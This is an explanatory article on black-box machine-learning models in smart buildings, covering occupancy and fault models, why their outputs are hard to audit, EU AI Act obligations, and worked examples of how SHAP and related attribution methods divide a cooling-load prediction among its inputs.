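# Explaining black-box models in smart buildings: post-hoc methods, their limits, and whether they help operators

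## What do learned models do in a smart building, and what is a post-hoc explanation?

A smart building uses software and sensor readings to run its heating, cooling, ventilation and lighting, and sometimes its batteries and solar panels. Much of that software follows rules that engineers wrote, but some now uses machine learning, which fits a model to past data. These models estimate whether anyone is in a room, forecast electricity demand, flag failing valves or pick temperature settings. Many are black boxes, meaning the path from their inputs to their output is too complex for a person to follow. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after the model has been trained.

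Energy use is the main reason for putting learned models into buildings. The building sector accounted for 28% of global final energy consumption in 2023, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in *Data Preprocessing Techniques for Machine Learning Towards Improving Building Energy Performance* (Mu, Cardelli and Ferrari, 2026). Heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) uses the largest share of a building's energy, and most of the models relate to it.

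### From a sensor reading to an action

A temperature sensor in a seminar room sends its reading to the building management system, the software that collects readings from across the building and sends commands to the equipment. In older buildings, this system often combines equipment and data sources that were not designed to work together. Zech, Hammes and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation*, give the example of a building with HVAC from the 1990s that uses the BACnet protocol, lighting from 2010 that uses DALI, newer sensors that use Modbus, and occupancy records in a separate database. Sensors drift out of calibration or fail without anyone noticing, and their timestamps may not match.

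Mu and colleagues divide the modelling work into four stages: collecting data, preprocessing it, training the model and deploying it. Preprocessing cleans the data by handling missing and impossible values, such as an outdoor temperature above 50 °C, and separates the rest into features and targets. Features are the inputs, which are always available to the model, and targets are the values it has to predict, which are available only during training. The task is regression if the target is continuous, such as next hour's electricity use, and classification if the target is a category, such as the type of fault.

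*LSTM-based Space Occupancy Prediction towards Efficient Building Energy Management* (Kim, 2020) describes a model that predicts whether anyone will be in a room during a coming interval, such as the next 30 minutes. The model is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that carries information forward from earlier readings. The data came from five rooms in a university building. Every minute from July 2019 to the start of February 2020, the building's system recorded airflow, the position of the damper (the plate that opens and closes an air duct), the command to the hot-water valve, the temperature of the supplied air, and the room's temperature and setpoints (the temperatures the system aims for). Kim added the hour, the weekday and the month. A scheduler could use the predictions to start the HVAC ten minutes before people arrive and stop it early when the room is about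 to empty.

Zech and colleagues stress that the effect of a new setpoint is delayed and depends on the heat stored in the building, the sun, the humidity and the capacity of the equipment, none of which the model controls directly. A post-hoc explanation covers only the step from the model's inputs to its output. It can show that a low airflow reading pushed the model towards "empty", but not that the airflow sensor was broken or that a valve stuck after the command went out.

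### The main uses

Kim's model is an example of occupancy estimation, which uses sensor data to infer whether a space has people in it, or how many. Kim estimated that scheduling by prediction would save 50% of HVAC energy on average, compared with the existing rules, and called the figure a theoretical bound. It is a bound because the calculation treats all the energy that the existing rules used in periods the model predicted to be empty as saved. A period wrongly predicted to be empty therefore adds to the saving, and the energy needed to warm the room again is left out.

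Activity recognition infers what people are doing. *Interpretable machine learning for building energy management* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2023), a review of 91 papers published up to June 2022, describes a convolutional neural network that detects indoor activity. This type of network slides small filters along the sensor signals to find patterns. The designer of this one added layers that let it rank the signals by importance.

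Energy forecasting predicts how much electricity, heating or cooling a building will need over the coming hours or days, so that operators can shift demand or prepare equipment. In one cooling-load model that Chen and colleagues discuss, the most recent consumption data influenced the next hour's forecast most. Anomaly detection uses similar data to find readings that do not fit the usual pattern. Chen and colleagues also describe a study of failing power meters in 145 office buildings, in which the researchers traced each anomaly to the inputs that contributed most to it.

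Fault diagnosis identifies the defect. *Explainability and Transparency of Classifiers for Air-Handling Unit Faults* presents a diagnosis method for air-handling units, which filter, heat, cool and move air through part of a building. The data come from a working unit in a commercial building. The classifier consists of boosted trees, which are many small decision trees that training adds one at a time so that each corrects the errors of those before it. The HVAC engineer sees a diagnosed fault together with a short history of the relevant readings.

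A learned controller chooses the action itself. It is usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward (for low energy use and comfortable temperatures, for instance) and gradually forms a policy, the rule that turns the building's current state into an action. In the BOREALIS project, Zech and colleagues apply this technique to HVAC and lighting in a university building with irregular occupancy and incomplete sensor coverage. Early experiments looked promising in simulation, but the gap between simulation and the real building was larger than the team had expected.

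### Why learned models, and which ones

Engineers can read fixed rules, but Zech and colleagues note that they set them when they commission a building and rarely update them, while the weather, the occupants and the condition of the equipment keep changing. A timetable that heats a floor on weekdays does so whether or not anyone comes in. Physical simulation is an older alternative, but it needs detailed information about each building, whereas Chen and colleagues point out that a learned model needs only historical data. For fault detection, learning from data also takes less expert knowledge than writing rules, and it can detect rare patterns that nobody foresaw.

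*The Double Readiness Gap in Machine Learning for Building Energy Management* (2026) reviews 61 papers. Of the 20 on load forecasting and energy monitoring, 15 use LSTMs or transformers, the latter being the neural networks behind large language models. Of the 24 on HVAC control, 20 use reinforcement learning. Random forests, which combine the outputs of many separately grown trees, and boosted trees both recur throughout the studies that Chen and colleagues list on forecasting, fault diagnosis and benchmarking one building against its peers.

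Learned models have so far replaced rules mostly in research papers. Of the 61 papers, 55 describe systems still in development, tested on public datasets, in simulation or offline on recorded building data. The only pilot in the sample used an optimiser with no learned component. The review may have missed some deployments, because it covers about a tenth of the 614 records screened and its coding relied on titles and abstracts. Zech and colleagues cite industrial deployments that saved energy across portfolios of buildings, but they too call field deployments rare.

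### What counts as an explanation

An interpretable model is one whose structure a person can read, such as a short decision tree or a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per input. Chen and colleagues cite an additive model for a combined heat and power plant. An engineer can see from its curves, without any further method, that the heating load falls linearly as the outdoor air warms and exponentially as solar radiation increases. The literature calls such approaches "ante-hoc" because the readability is there before training ends.

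The usual argument for black boxes is accuracy, but a developer has to measure how much less accurate a readable model would be for each task. Chen and colleagues describe a trade-off in which models become harder to read as they become more accurate. Yet their review includes a case study in which k-nearest neighbours, which predicts from the most similar past cases, forecast load about as accurately as random forests and boosted trees.

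Post-hoc methods explain a black box without changing it. Many are model-agnostic, meaning they need only the model's inputs and outputs and so work on any type of model. The two most common in buildings are SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs using an idea from cooperative game theory, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour around one case. Model-specific methods rely on the internals of one type of model. For example, integrated gradients, the method used in the study of 145 office buildings, needs the derivatives of a neural network and does not work on a decision tree. SHAP is model-agnostic in principle, but Arabzadeh and Frank (2025) note in *A Four-Dimensional Analysis of Explainable AI in Energy Forecasting* that it also has an optimised version that works only on tree-based models.

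Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers a single prediction. If Kim's model predicts that a seminar room will be empty at half past four, a local explanation might be that low airflow and the late hour pushed the prediction towards "empty". A global explanation describes the model's behaviour across all its cases, for example that the hour of the day matters more than the valve command. Researchers often build a global explanation by averaging SHAP values over many cases, but this can hide an input that matters a great deal on a few days of the year.

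Chen and colleagues list inconsistent terminology among the field's main problems, and Kök, Okay and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Internet of Things*, note that researchers use "explainable AI" and "interpretable machine learning" interchangeably. Under either term, the explanation describes the model, and Chen and colleagues caution that a model can be easy to understand and still be a poor approximation of reality.

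### Four people with different questions

Suppose now that the prediction was wrong, and the heating goes off while a seminar is still running.

The developer who trained the model wants to know whether it learned to pick up signs of people in the room or only learned the timetable for the months covered by the training data. The developer can reasonably start with an account of which inputs drive the model's predictions across many cases.

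An operator or HVAC engineer must decide whether to believe a model's output and what to do about it. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that flags a chiller as inefficient. The operator needs to know where the fault is, what caused it and, more importantly, how it might be fixed. Zech and colleagues add that facility managers are also legally responsible for safety and comfort, so they must be able to override the system and explain its failures to tenants or regulators. They warn that operators will disable a system they do not trust. They base this on experience in two ongoing projects and do not claim a formal empirical method.

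Occupants want to know why the room is cold and whether they can change it. A chart of SHAP values is of little use to them. Zech and colleagues recommend simple dashboards, visual feedback and plain-language summaries.

An outside auditor, such as a regulator, later checks whether the records show what the system did and why. How much the law requires is open to dispute. Zech and colleagues state that the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, classifies building AI as low-risk. *The Double Readiness Gap in Machine Learning for Building Energy Management* places 23 of its 61 papers in a borderline group, most of them on reinforcement-learning controllers. It is unclear from their abstracts whether the equipment is part of critical infrastructure. If it is, the Act's documentation and logging duties for high-risk systems could apply.

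### What researchers have explained so far

Kök and colleagues, drawing on the computer scientist Finale Doshi-Velez, name three situations in which a model's output needs no explanation: the drawbacks of explaining outweigh the benefits, mistakes do little harm, or people already understand the problem well from long practice. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that building operators need reasons for a fault alarm but usually do not need to know why a model forecast a particular cooling load.

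Of the 91 papers in the review by Chen and colleagues, 61.5% concern predicting load or power generation. Regression tasks account for 75 papers, and classification tasks such as fault diagnosis for only 13. Post-hoc methods appear in 51 papers and ante-hoc methods in 40. SHAP is the most common post-hoc technique, followed by LIME. Regression is probably more common partly because its data is easier to collect, since meters record electricity use automatically while an engineer typically has to label faults by hand.

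Newer reviews do not settle whether the balance has shifted. Arabzadeh and Frank report that 62% of 50 studies from 2020 to 2025 used post-hoc methods, particularly SHAP. But they excluded fault detection, so their sample cannot show how much attention faults now receive. They also included forecasts of electricity prices and renewable generation. Haghighat, MohammadiSavadkoohi and Shafiabady (2025), in *Applications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) and interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, analysed 32 papers covering fault detection and energy monitoring as well as prediction. *A Systematic Review of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Urban Building Energy Modeling* (2025), which covers models of whole districts and cities, lists occupancy behaviour among the underexplored subjects and notes that few studies use model-specific methods.

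Outside this specialist literature, few papers on learned models in buildings mention explanation in their abstracts. Only 3 of the 61 abstracts in *The Double Readiness Gap in Machine Learning for Building Energy Management* address transparency. The number of papers that address it is probably higher, because a check of 12 full texts found transparency material in four papers whose abstracts had none. The abstracts that did address it often cited evidence internal to the model, such as attention weights, which determine how much a neural network emphasises each part of its input. An operator deciding whether to override a setpoint would still have to work out what those weights mean for the building.

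## Why are these models hard to audit?

Auditing a model involves checking its outputs against what happened in the building and judging whether the pattern behind a good result is likely to hold next year. Post-hoc explanations can help with that judgment. Checking the outputs requires a reliable record of who was in the room or which valve was stuck, and buildings seldom keep one. The readings they do keep come from sensors that respond late or drift, and the controller has already changed the conditions those sensors measure.

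### Missing labels

A label is the correct answer for one case, and a developer needs labels both to train a classifier and to score it. For occupancy, somebody has to count the people in the room or install a device that does. A door counter that misses one person leaving a seminar will show the room as occupied all night. A camera could correct the count, but it records identifiable people. Zech and colleagues point out that European data protection law requires a justification for recording when people arrive and where they sit, and they advise collecting only the data that the control loop needs. That protects occupants and makes the system less dependent on fragile sensors, but it also leaves an auditor with less data to check the predictions against.

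Fault labels depend on inspections. A work order gives the date a technician found a stuck damper, which may be weeks after it stuck, so the developer has to guess which earlier readings to mark as faulty. Many units will have had no inspection. If the developer marks those as healthy, a model that correctly flags an undiscovered fault gets a worse score.

Researchers can avoid this in a test facility, where they can introduce a fault on purpose and record when it began. In *Feature Sensitivity Analysis for Enhanced HVAC Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, Hosseini Gourabpasi, Jalaei and Nik-Bakht used test-facility data on a rooftop air-conditioning unit, with faults such as a fouled condenser and a biased thermostat. They caution that such models aren't feasible in practice because test facilities have many more sensors than ordinary buildings. Diagnosing faults was also harder than detecting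 them. For room-temperature readings, they report that a neural network reached 85% accuracy in detection and 41% in diagnosis.

Even the label "normal" can be uncertain. In *Introducing Causality to Symptom Baseline Estimation*, Lu, Wang and colleagues describe the first step of fault detection as a search for deviations from expected operation, which they note is hard to establish when a building's documentation is incomplete or its control strategy is complex. The developer then has to estimate normal operation before anyone can tell whether a reading deviates from it.

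### Late and faulty readings

Many occupancy models rely on a proxy, a quantity that changes when people are present. Carbon dioxide is a common one because people exhale it, but it takes time to build up. Take a seminar room of 200 cubic metres that receives 600 cubic metres of outdoor air an hour. Twenty people walk in, each exhaling about 18 litres of carbon dioxide an hour. If the air mixes evenly, the concentration after *t* hours exceeds the outdoor level by

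(G / Q) × (1 − e^(−Qt/V))

where G is the carbon dioxide that the group gives off (0.36 cubic metres an hour), Q is the ventilation rate and V is the volume of the room. The excess climbs towards 600 parts per million but takes about 14 minutes to get halfway.

A model that treats anything above 300 parts per million as a sign of people would therefore classify the room as empty for the first 14 minutes of the seminar, and as occupied for about 14 minutes after everyone has left. If the system stores a reading only every 15 minutes, the delay can be twice as long. One person working alone in the same room adds just 30 parts per million, which may be smaller than the sensor's error. A local explanation produced five minutes into the seminar would correctly show that low carbon dioxide pushed the prediction towards "empty", and an auditor unaware of the lag might take that for a good reason.

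Sensor drift is hard to find because it leaves the records consistent. Suppose a thermostat reads 1 °C too high and the setpoint is 21 °C. The heating stops when the room is only at 20 °C, so the log shows the target temperature while the people in the room are cold. The same thermostat supplies both the training data and the test data, so the error may not lower the model's score. A technician would have to put a second sensor next to the first to discover the error.

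A failed temperature sensor may keep sending its last value, which looks like a very steady room temperature. Zech and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what the system should do when each input is missing or out of date, and switching to a conservative written rule when data quality falls below a threshold. An auditor would also need a log of when the system switched, because post-hoc explanations of the learned model do not apply while the written rule is in control.

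Adding sensors does not necessarily help. *A novel evaluation method of measurement sensitivities* describes building data as "data rich, but information poor", because many of the measurements an automation system collects do not respond to faults in the HVAC equipment.

### Inputs that move together

On a summer workday, outdoor temperature, sunlight, the number of people indoors and electricity use all rise through the morning, so a model could forecast the cooling load from any of them. One version might rely on the number of people and another on the hour of the day, and both could score equally well on ordinary weekdays. Their forecasts would differ on a public holiday, when nobody comes in. If the test data contain no holidays, the developer cannot tell from the scores which version is better.

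Hosseini Gourabpasi and colleagues trained three tree-based classifiers on the same data and ranked the inputs by importance. The condenser's outlet pressure came first in all three rankings. The discharge temperature of the second refrigerant circuit came second for the single decision tree, third for the boosted trees and tenth for the random forest. Humidity readings from neighbouring rooms make up much of all three lists, but in different orders. Part of the disagreement may come from the boosted trees using a different measure of importance from the other two. But when readings carry nearly the same information, a model can also use any of them, and small differences in training determine which. Such correlation between inputs also distorts feature attributions.

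An engineer who reads such a ranking as a list of likely causes could inspect the wrong part of the unit.

### When the controller changes the data

Several inputs to Kim's occupancy model, such as the airflow and the damper position, are actions of the existing control system or direct results of them. If a timetable opens the dampers at eight every weekday, high airflow at eight reflects the timetable and is only indirect evidence of people. If a scheduler acts on the model's predictions and the model wrongly predicts an empty room, the scheduler will reduce the ventilation. The lower airflow then pushes the next prediction further towards "empty". Anyone reading the log afterwards would find low airflow and a prediction that agrees with it.

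A building's control system can remove the signal that a model needs. Some ventilation systems open the damper further as carbon dioxide rises. If the controller holds the concentration at a fixed target, the reading is much the same with 30 people in the room as with 15, and only the damper position reflects the difference. Control can also hide faults. When a leaking heating valve warms the supply air, the controller opens the cooling valve to compensate, so the unit heats and cools at once while the room stays at its setpoint. An audit based on room temperature would miss the fault.

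A controller is even harder to judge because the records show only the results of the actions it took, not how much energy the building would have used under the old rules. Web companies answer such questions with A/B tests, which give two groups of users different versions at the same time. Zech and colleagues call this impossible in buildings, since conflicting strategies in adjacent occupied zones could waste energy and make people uncomfortable. They also rule out shadow deployment of HVAC controllers, in which a new controller issues commands that no equipment carries out. The likely reason is that the building never responds to those commands, so after the first one, the new controller is working from temperatures that its own actions would have changed.

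A team can compare an old and a new controller in the field by running them on alternate days, although the walls and floors carry heat from one day into the next. *Why Has Advanced Commercial HVAC Control Not Yet Achieved Its Promise?* (Henze, Kircher and Braun, 2024) cites a review of 56 field tests of advanced controllers published between 2005 and 2023. It also describes a team that cut the energy use of an office building's rooftop units by about 40% over 31 test days. The tests ran between the heating and cooling seasons in the mild climate of Northern California, so they are weak evidence for how the controller would perform in a hot August or a cold January.

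### Different buildings, changing uses

Zech and colleagues write, "Each building is a prototype". The same type of air-handling unit may serve lecture halls in one building and laboratories in another, with sensors in different places and a different repair history. Model predictive control uses a model of the building to simulate the coming hours and choose the best actions. Henze and colleagues report that installing it on two floors of an office building took 10 person-months of engineering work. A team that installed it on five floors of another building concluded that the energy savings alone would probably not justify the initial cost in everyday projects. An auditor would also have to start much of the work afresh in each building, because they need to learn what each sensor measures and which equipment it belongs to.

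A building can also change after its data are recorded, as when a tenant moves out, a seminar room becomes an office, or a contractor replaces a chiller. Kim's data end in early February 2020, weeks before the pandemic emptied university buildings. A model that had learned the teaching timetable from those data would have kept predicting seminars. The data also contain no readings from March to June, although the month is one of the model's inputs. The model's output for those months would depend on how it extrapolates, and no test on the recorded data could show whether that output was sensible.

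### Why a high test score can mislead

Developers score a model on test data kept out of training. The score is only meaningful if the test cases are as new to the model as the cases it will be used on. This condition fails when there is leakage, which means that training included information about the test cases that would not be available in real use.

A random split of building data almost always causes leakage. Suppose a developer has a reading every 15 minutes and randomly assigns 80% to training and 20% to testing. About 96% of test readings will have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set, since the chance that both neighbours are in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If a test reading is from 2:30 on a Tuesday afternoon, the model has probably trained on the reading from 2:15, when the temperature and airflow were almost the same and the same people were in the room.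 It can get the answer right by matching the two readings, without having learned any sign of occupancy that would apply the following week. The overlap is more direct for a model that uses the previous four hours as input, since two consecutive cases share 15 of their 16 readings.

In a split by time, the model is trained on the earlier months and tested on the later ones. This is closer to real use, where the model always predicts the future. The developer should leave a gap between the two periods at least as long as the history the model uses, and should calculate averages and fill in missing values without using data from the test period. The score will usually be lower than with a random split. A single split by time tests the model only on the season at the end of the data, so it is better to repeat the test with several cut-off dates.

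A split by building keeps every reading from some buildings out of training, which tests whether the model will work in a building it has never seen. A developer could split Kim's data by room in the same way, but five rooms give only five tests, all within one university building. Similarly, a valve that sticks for three weeks produces 2,016 faulty readings but is still one fault, so all its readings belong on the same side of the split.

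Explanations can sometimes expose leakage. If the month is the most important input in a dataset that contains each month only once, the developer has reason to suspect that the model is identifying particular weeks. But a model can also identify a particular afternoon by its exact temperatures and airflows, which would look like reasonable inputs in an explanation.

### False alarms

A model can also pass a fair test and still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. A hypothetical site with 50 air-handling units, each read every 15 minutes, produces 4,800 readings a day. If 0.1% of the readings are faulty, and the model catches all of them but also raises a false alarm on 0.3% of the healthy readings, it will raise about 5 true alarms and 14 false ones each day.

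Of the 4,800 readings a day, about 5 (0.1%) are faulty, and all of them trigger an alarm. So do about 14 (0.3%) of the healthy readings. The operator therefore gets around 19 alarms a day, of which only about a quarter are correct. The model's overall accuracy is 99.7%, which is lower than the 99.9% a model would reach by never raising an alarm.

Most of the model's alarms are false because faults are rare. If the test set had contained equal numbers of faulty and healthy readings, 99.7% of the alarms would have been right. With the site's real proportion of faults, the false-alarm rate (the share of healthy readings that trigger an alarm) would have to fall to 0.1% for half of the alarms to be right. At 0.03%, about 77% would be right. An auditor therefore needs to know how common faults were in the test data and how common they are in the building.

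The daily average also doesn't show how the alarms are spread over time. Faults last, so an average of 4.8 faulty readings a day could mean that one unit is faulty for a whole day once every 20 days. On the other 19 days, every alarm would be false. An operator could wait for two consecutive alarms from the same unit before acting. If false alarms were independent, that would reduce them to about one pair every 23 days across the site. But consecutive readings are similar, so a drifting sensor that sets off one false alarm will probably set off the next.

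Each of the 19 alarms can come with a post-hoc explanation. For a false alarm, the explanation describes how the model arrived at "faulty", and it may look as plausible as the explanation of a real fault.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act will require few building systems to be explainable, and as of December 2026 it requires none. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output, but it does not prescribe a method. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Annex III includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, while Annex I refers to product laws such as those on lifts and gas appliances. Under the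 amendment, a system that serves only non-safety aspects of optimisation, automation or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. This excludes most energy forecasting, occupancy estimation and comfort control, so Zech and colleagues are right to call building AI low-risk in most cases, though not in all. A system that prevents dangerous gas leaks from a boiler could be high-risk if the product also needs third-party certification. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) predate the amendment but are consistent with it. Their examples classify a fire-alarm controller in a cloud computing centre as high-risk, but not a system that forecasts electricity demand for a grid. Systems already in use when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly,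 but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, but not in the Annex III category that covers heating and electricity supply.

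## How does feature attribution work, and what does an attribution mean?

Feature attribution gives each input of a model a number for how much it moved one prediction away from a reference value. If a model predicts 60 kW of cooling power and the reference is 18 kW, the attributions divide the 42 kW difference among the inputs, such as the number of people in the building and the outdoor temperature. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a feature attribution method based on the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to share the payoff of a cooperative game among its players.

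### The Shapley value

In a cooperative game, each possible group of players earns a payoff. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. What one employee adds depends on who else is there. Shapley's solution is to imagine the players arriving one at a time, in every possible order, and to average how much the payoff rises when a given player arrives.

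For a model, the players are the inputs and the payoff is the prediction. The Shapley value of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where M is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out *i*. |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and the exclamation mark means a factorial (3! is 3 × 2 × 1). The term v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S have their real values. The second bracket is therefore the change in output when the real value of *i* joins them. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before *i*. With three inputs there are six orders. Input *i* comes first in two of them, so the empty set has a weight of 1/3.

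Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a given v, only Shapley values have three properties at once. Local accuracy means the attributions and the reference value add up to the prediction. Missingness means an absent input gets zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that an input contributes more, that input's attribution does not fall.

The proof does not determine v. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the software has to fill in another value, and the attributions depend on which value it uses.

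### One prediction, two answers

Suppose a model predicts a building's cooling power in kW as

P = 10 + 0.5N + (T − 22) + 0.05N(T − 22)

for N people and an outdoor temperature T of at least 22 °C. The last term makes each person add more to the load on a hot day. With 40 people at 32 °C, the model predicts 60 kW. To explain that figure against a reference of 10 people at 24 °C, the software needs four predictions:

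| People | Outdoor temperature | Predicted power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24 °C | 18 kW |
| 40 | 24 °C | 36 kW |
| 10 | 32 °C | 30 kW |
| 40 | 32 °C | 60 kW |

If the number of people changes first, it adds 18 kW (from 18 to 36). If it changes after the temperature, it adds 30 kW (from 30 to 60). The average, 24 kW, is the attribution for people. The temperature adds 12 kW if it changes first and 24 kW if it changes second, so its attribution is 18 kW. The two attributions add up to the whole difference of 42 kW.

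Changing the two inputs separately would add a total of only 30 kW. The other 12 kW come from changing them together, and the Shapley value assigns half to each input. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, show how to report such joint effects separately, which here would give 18 kW for people, 12 kW for temperature and 12 kW for the combination. They also asked 34 people to divide the credit for a joint effect between two symptoms of a disease, and the most common answer was an equal split. An equal split is still a convention that no measurement in the building could confirm.

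Now suppose the reference is 10 people at 32 °C, for which the model predicts 30 kW. The temperature is the same in both cases, so the number of people accounts for the entire difference of 30 kW. The temperature's share has fallen from 18 kW to zero, although the model and the moment are the same.

Both answers are correct. The first explains why the building needs more cooling than it would with 10 people on a mild day. The second explains why it needs more than it would with 10 people in the same heat, which is what an operator needs to know when deciding whether to move a seminar to another building. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) show the same effect with the product of two inputs. They conclude that every such method depends on choices of this kind, and recommend that researchers report those choices with the attributions.

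In practice, the reference is usually a set of background data, such as 100 cases from the training records. The software computes attributions against each case and averages them. If the background data consisted of the two references above, the base value would be 24 kW, with attributions of 27 kW for people and 9 kW for temperature. If the background data came only from July afternoons, the attributions would explain why a prediction differs from the average prediction for July afternoons, rather than from the average for the whole year.

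A single reference case can also be arbitrary. Chen, Covert and colleagues warn against setting every input to zero, because the meaning of zero depends on how the data are coded. An outdoor temperature of zero is the freezing point in Celsius but about −18 °C in Fahrenheit, so converting the units would change the attributions of an otherwise identical model. Averages have a similar problem with yes-or-no inputs, since the average of a window contact might be 0.3, a value the sensor never sends.

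### Kernel SHAP

An exact calculation needs v(S) for every set of inputs, which means 1,024 sets for 10 inputs and more than a million for 20. Kernel SHAP, a model-agnostic method that Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper, estimates the Shapley values from a sample of the sets.

1. The software draws a sample of sets of inputs.
2. For each set, it builds hybrid cases in which the inputs in the set keep their real values and the rest take values from the background data. It runs the model on these cases and averages the outputs to estimate v(S).
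3. It gives each set a weight of (M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)], where s is the number of inputs in the set and C(M, s) is the number of different sets of that size.
4. It fits a linear model to the estimates, with one coefficient for each input. The coefficients must add up to the difference between the prediction and the reference value.

When a model has 10 inputs, a set of one or nine inputs gets 70 times the weight of a set of five. With these weights, the coefficients equal the Shapley values if the software uses every set.

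The cooling example is small enough to check by hand. The real number of people alone raises the prediction by 18 kW and the real temperature alone raises it by 12 kW, but the two coefficients must add up to 42 kW. The fit with the smallest squared error adds 6 kW to each, which again gives 24 kW for the number of people and 18 kW for the temperature. With many inputs and a limited sample, two runs on the same case can give different attributions.

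### Tree SHAP

Tree SHAP is the faster method for tree-based models. Lundberg and colleagues describe a slow version first, which is easier to follow.

Consider a small tree that also predicts cooling power. It first checks whether the outdoor temperature is above 28 °C, and if not, it predicts 20 kW. On hotter days it checks whether there are more than 25 people, and predicts 60 kW if there are and 40 kW if there are not. It was trained on 200 cases:

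| | More than 25 people | 25 people or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Above 28 °C | 20 cases | 20 cases |
| 28 °C or below | 5 cases | 155 cases |

For 40 people at 32 °C, the tree predicts 60 kW. To find v(S) when only the number of people is known, the algorithm follows both temperature branches, because the temperature is unknown, and weights each by its share of the training cases. The hot branch has 20% of the training cases and leads to 60 kW, while the other branch leads to 20 kW, so v(S) is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 20 = 28 kW. The same method gives 50 kW when only the temperature is known and 26 kW when neither is known. The Shapley formula then attributes 6 kW to people and 28 kW to temperature.

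The slow version repeats this for every set of inputs. The fast version goes through the tree once, tracking at each branch the proportion of sets of each size that would go that way. For a model made of many trees, it adds up the results from each tree. The slow version's running time doubles with each extra input, while the fast version's grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth. Lundberg and colleagues report that the fast version takes 0.08 seconds to explain a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 inputs.

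The 20% weight for the hot branch is questionable because 80% of the training cases with more than 25 people (20 of 25) were hot. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) traces this problem to the algorithm's assumption that the input used at a split is independent of the others.

As a result, the attributions depend on how the tree is arranged. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) presents two trees that give the same output for every input, yet Tree SHAP ranks the inputs differently. The small tree shows the same effect if it checks the number of people first and the temperature second. Its predictions stay the same, but the algorithm now reaches the temperature split through the branch for more than 25 people, where 80% of the cases were hot. It attributes 21.75 kW to the number of people and 12.25 kW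 to temperature, reversing their order of importance.

This happens with the path-dependent variant of Tree SHAP, which takes its weights from the tree and needs no background data. The interventional variant uses background data, as Kernel SHAP does. With the 200 training cases as background, it attributes 9.75 kW to people and 24.25 kW to temperature, however the tree is arranged. Filom and colleagues note that the interventional variant needs a large background set to be accurate, but that its running time grows with the set's size. If a study reports only "SHAP values" for a tree model, readers can't tell which variant was used.

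### Permutation importance and gradient maps

Permutation importance is an older, global measure. The software shuffles the values of one input across the test cases and measures how much the model's average error rises. If shuffling the temperature column raises the error of a load forecast from 5 kW to 9 kW, the importance of temperature is 4 kW. Unlike SHAP, permutation importance needs the correct answers, so it is hard to apply to faults that nobody has labelled.

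*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) presents combining SHAP values from many cases as a way to see a model's overall structure. This can rank features differently from shuffling each one and measuring how much the test error rises. For example, if a model has learned a chance pattern in the weekday, the weekday affects its predictions and gets large SHAP values, but shuffling it might leave the test error unchanged because the pattern didn't make predictions on the test data more accurate.

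Many tree libraries report a third measure, gain, which is the total reduction in training error from all the splits on an input. Lundberg and colleagues show that gain can fall when an input becomes more important. In their example, one model outputs 80 if a patient has both a fever and a cough, and 0 otherwise. A second model adds 10 whenever the patient has a cough. Cough matters more in the second model but has a lower gain, because the tree now splits on cough first and most of the reduction in error comes from the later split on fever. Rankings by gain, including those in many building studies, can therefore put inputs in the wrong order.

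Gradient-based maps are used for neural networks. The gradient is the change in output per unit change in an input. In the cooling formula at 40 people and 32 °C, the gradients are 1 kW per person and 3 kW per degree. These numbers have different units and apply only to small changes. Multiplying them by the full differences from the first reference, which are 30 people and 8 degrees, gives 30 kW and 24 kW. Their total of 54 kW exceeds the actual difference of 42 kW.

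Integrated gradients, a method that Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues published in 2017, corrects this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from the reference to the case. The averages are 0.8 kW per person and 2.25 kW per degree. Multiplying them by the differences from the reference, 30 people and 8 degrees, gives attributions of 24 kW and 18 kW. These match the Shapley values for this formula, but the two methods don't agree for every model. Integrated gradients also needs a reference, so the choice between a mild day and a hot one matters just as much. When the inputs are a series of readings, software can draw the attributions as a grid of sensors against time, with darker cells for larger values.

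### From a time window to a list of features

SHAP takes one row of features per case, but many building models take a window of recent readings. The usual solution is to flatten the window into a single row. Noorchenarboo and Grolinger (2025), in *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data*, used 48 time steps of 10 quantities, including past consumption, the weather and the hour. That makes 480 features, because the same quantity at two different time steps, such as the temperature one step ago and two steps ago, counts as two features. These features have about 3 × 10¹⁴⁴ possible subsets, so Kernel SHAP can only sample a tiny fraction of them.

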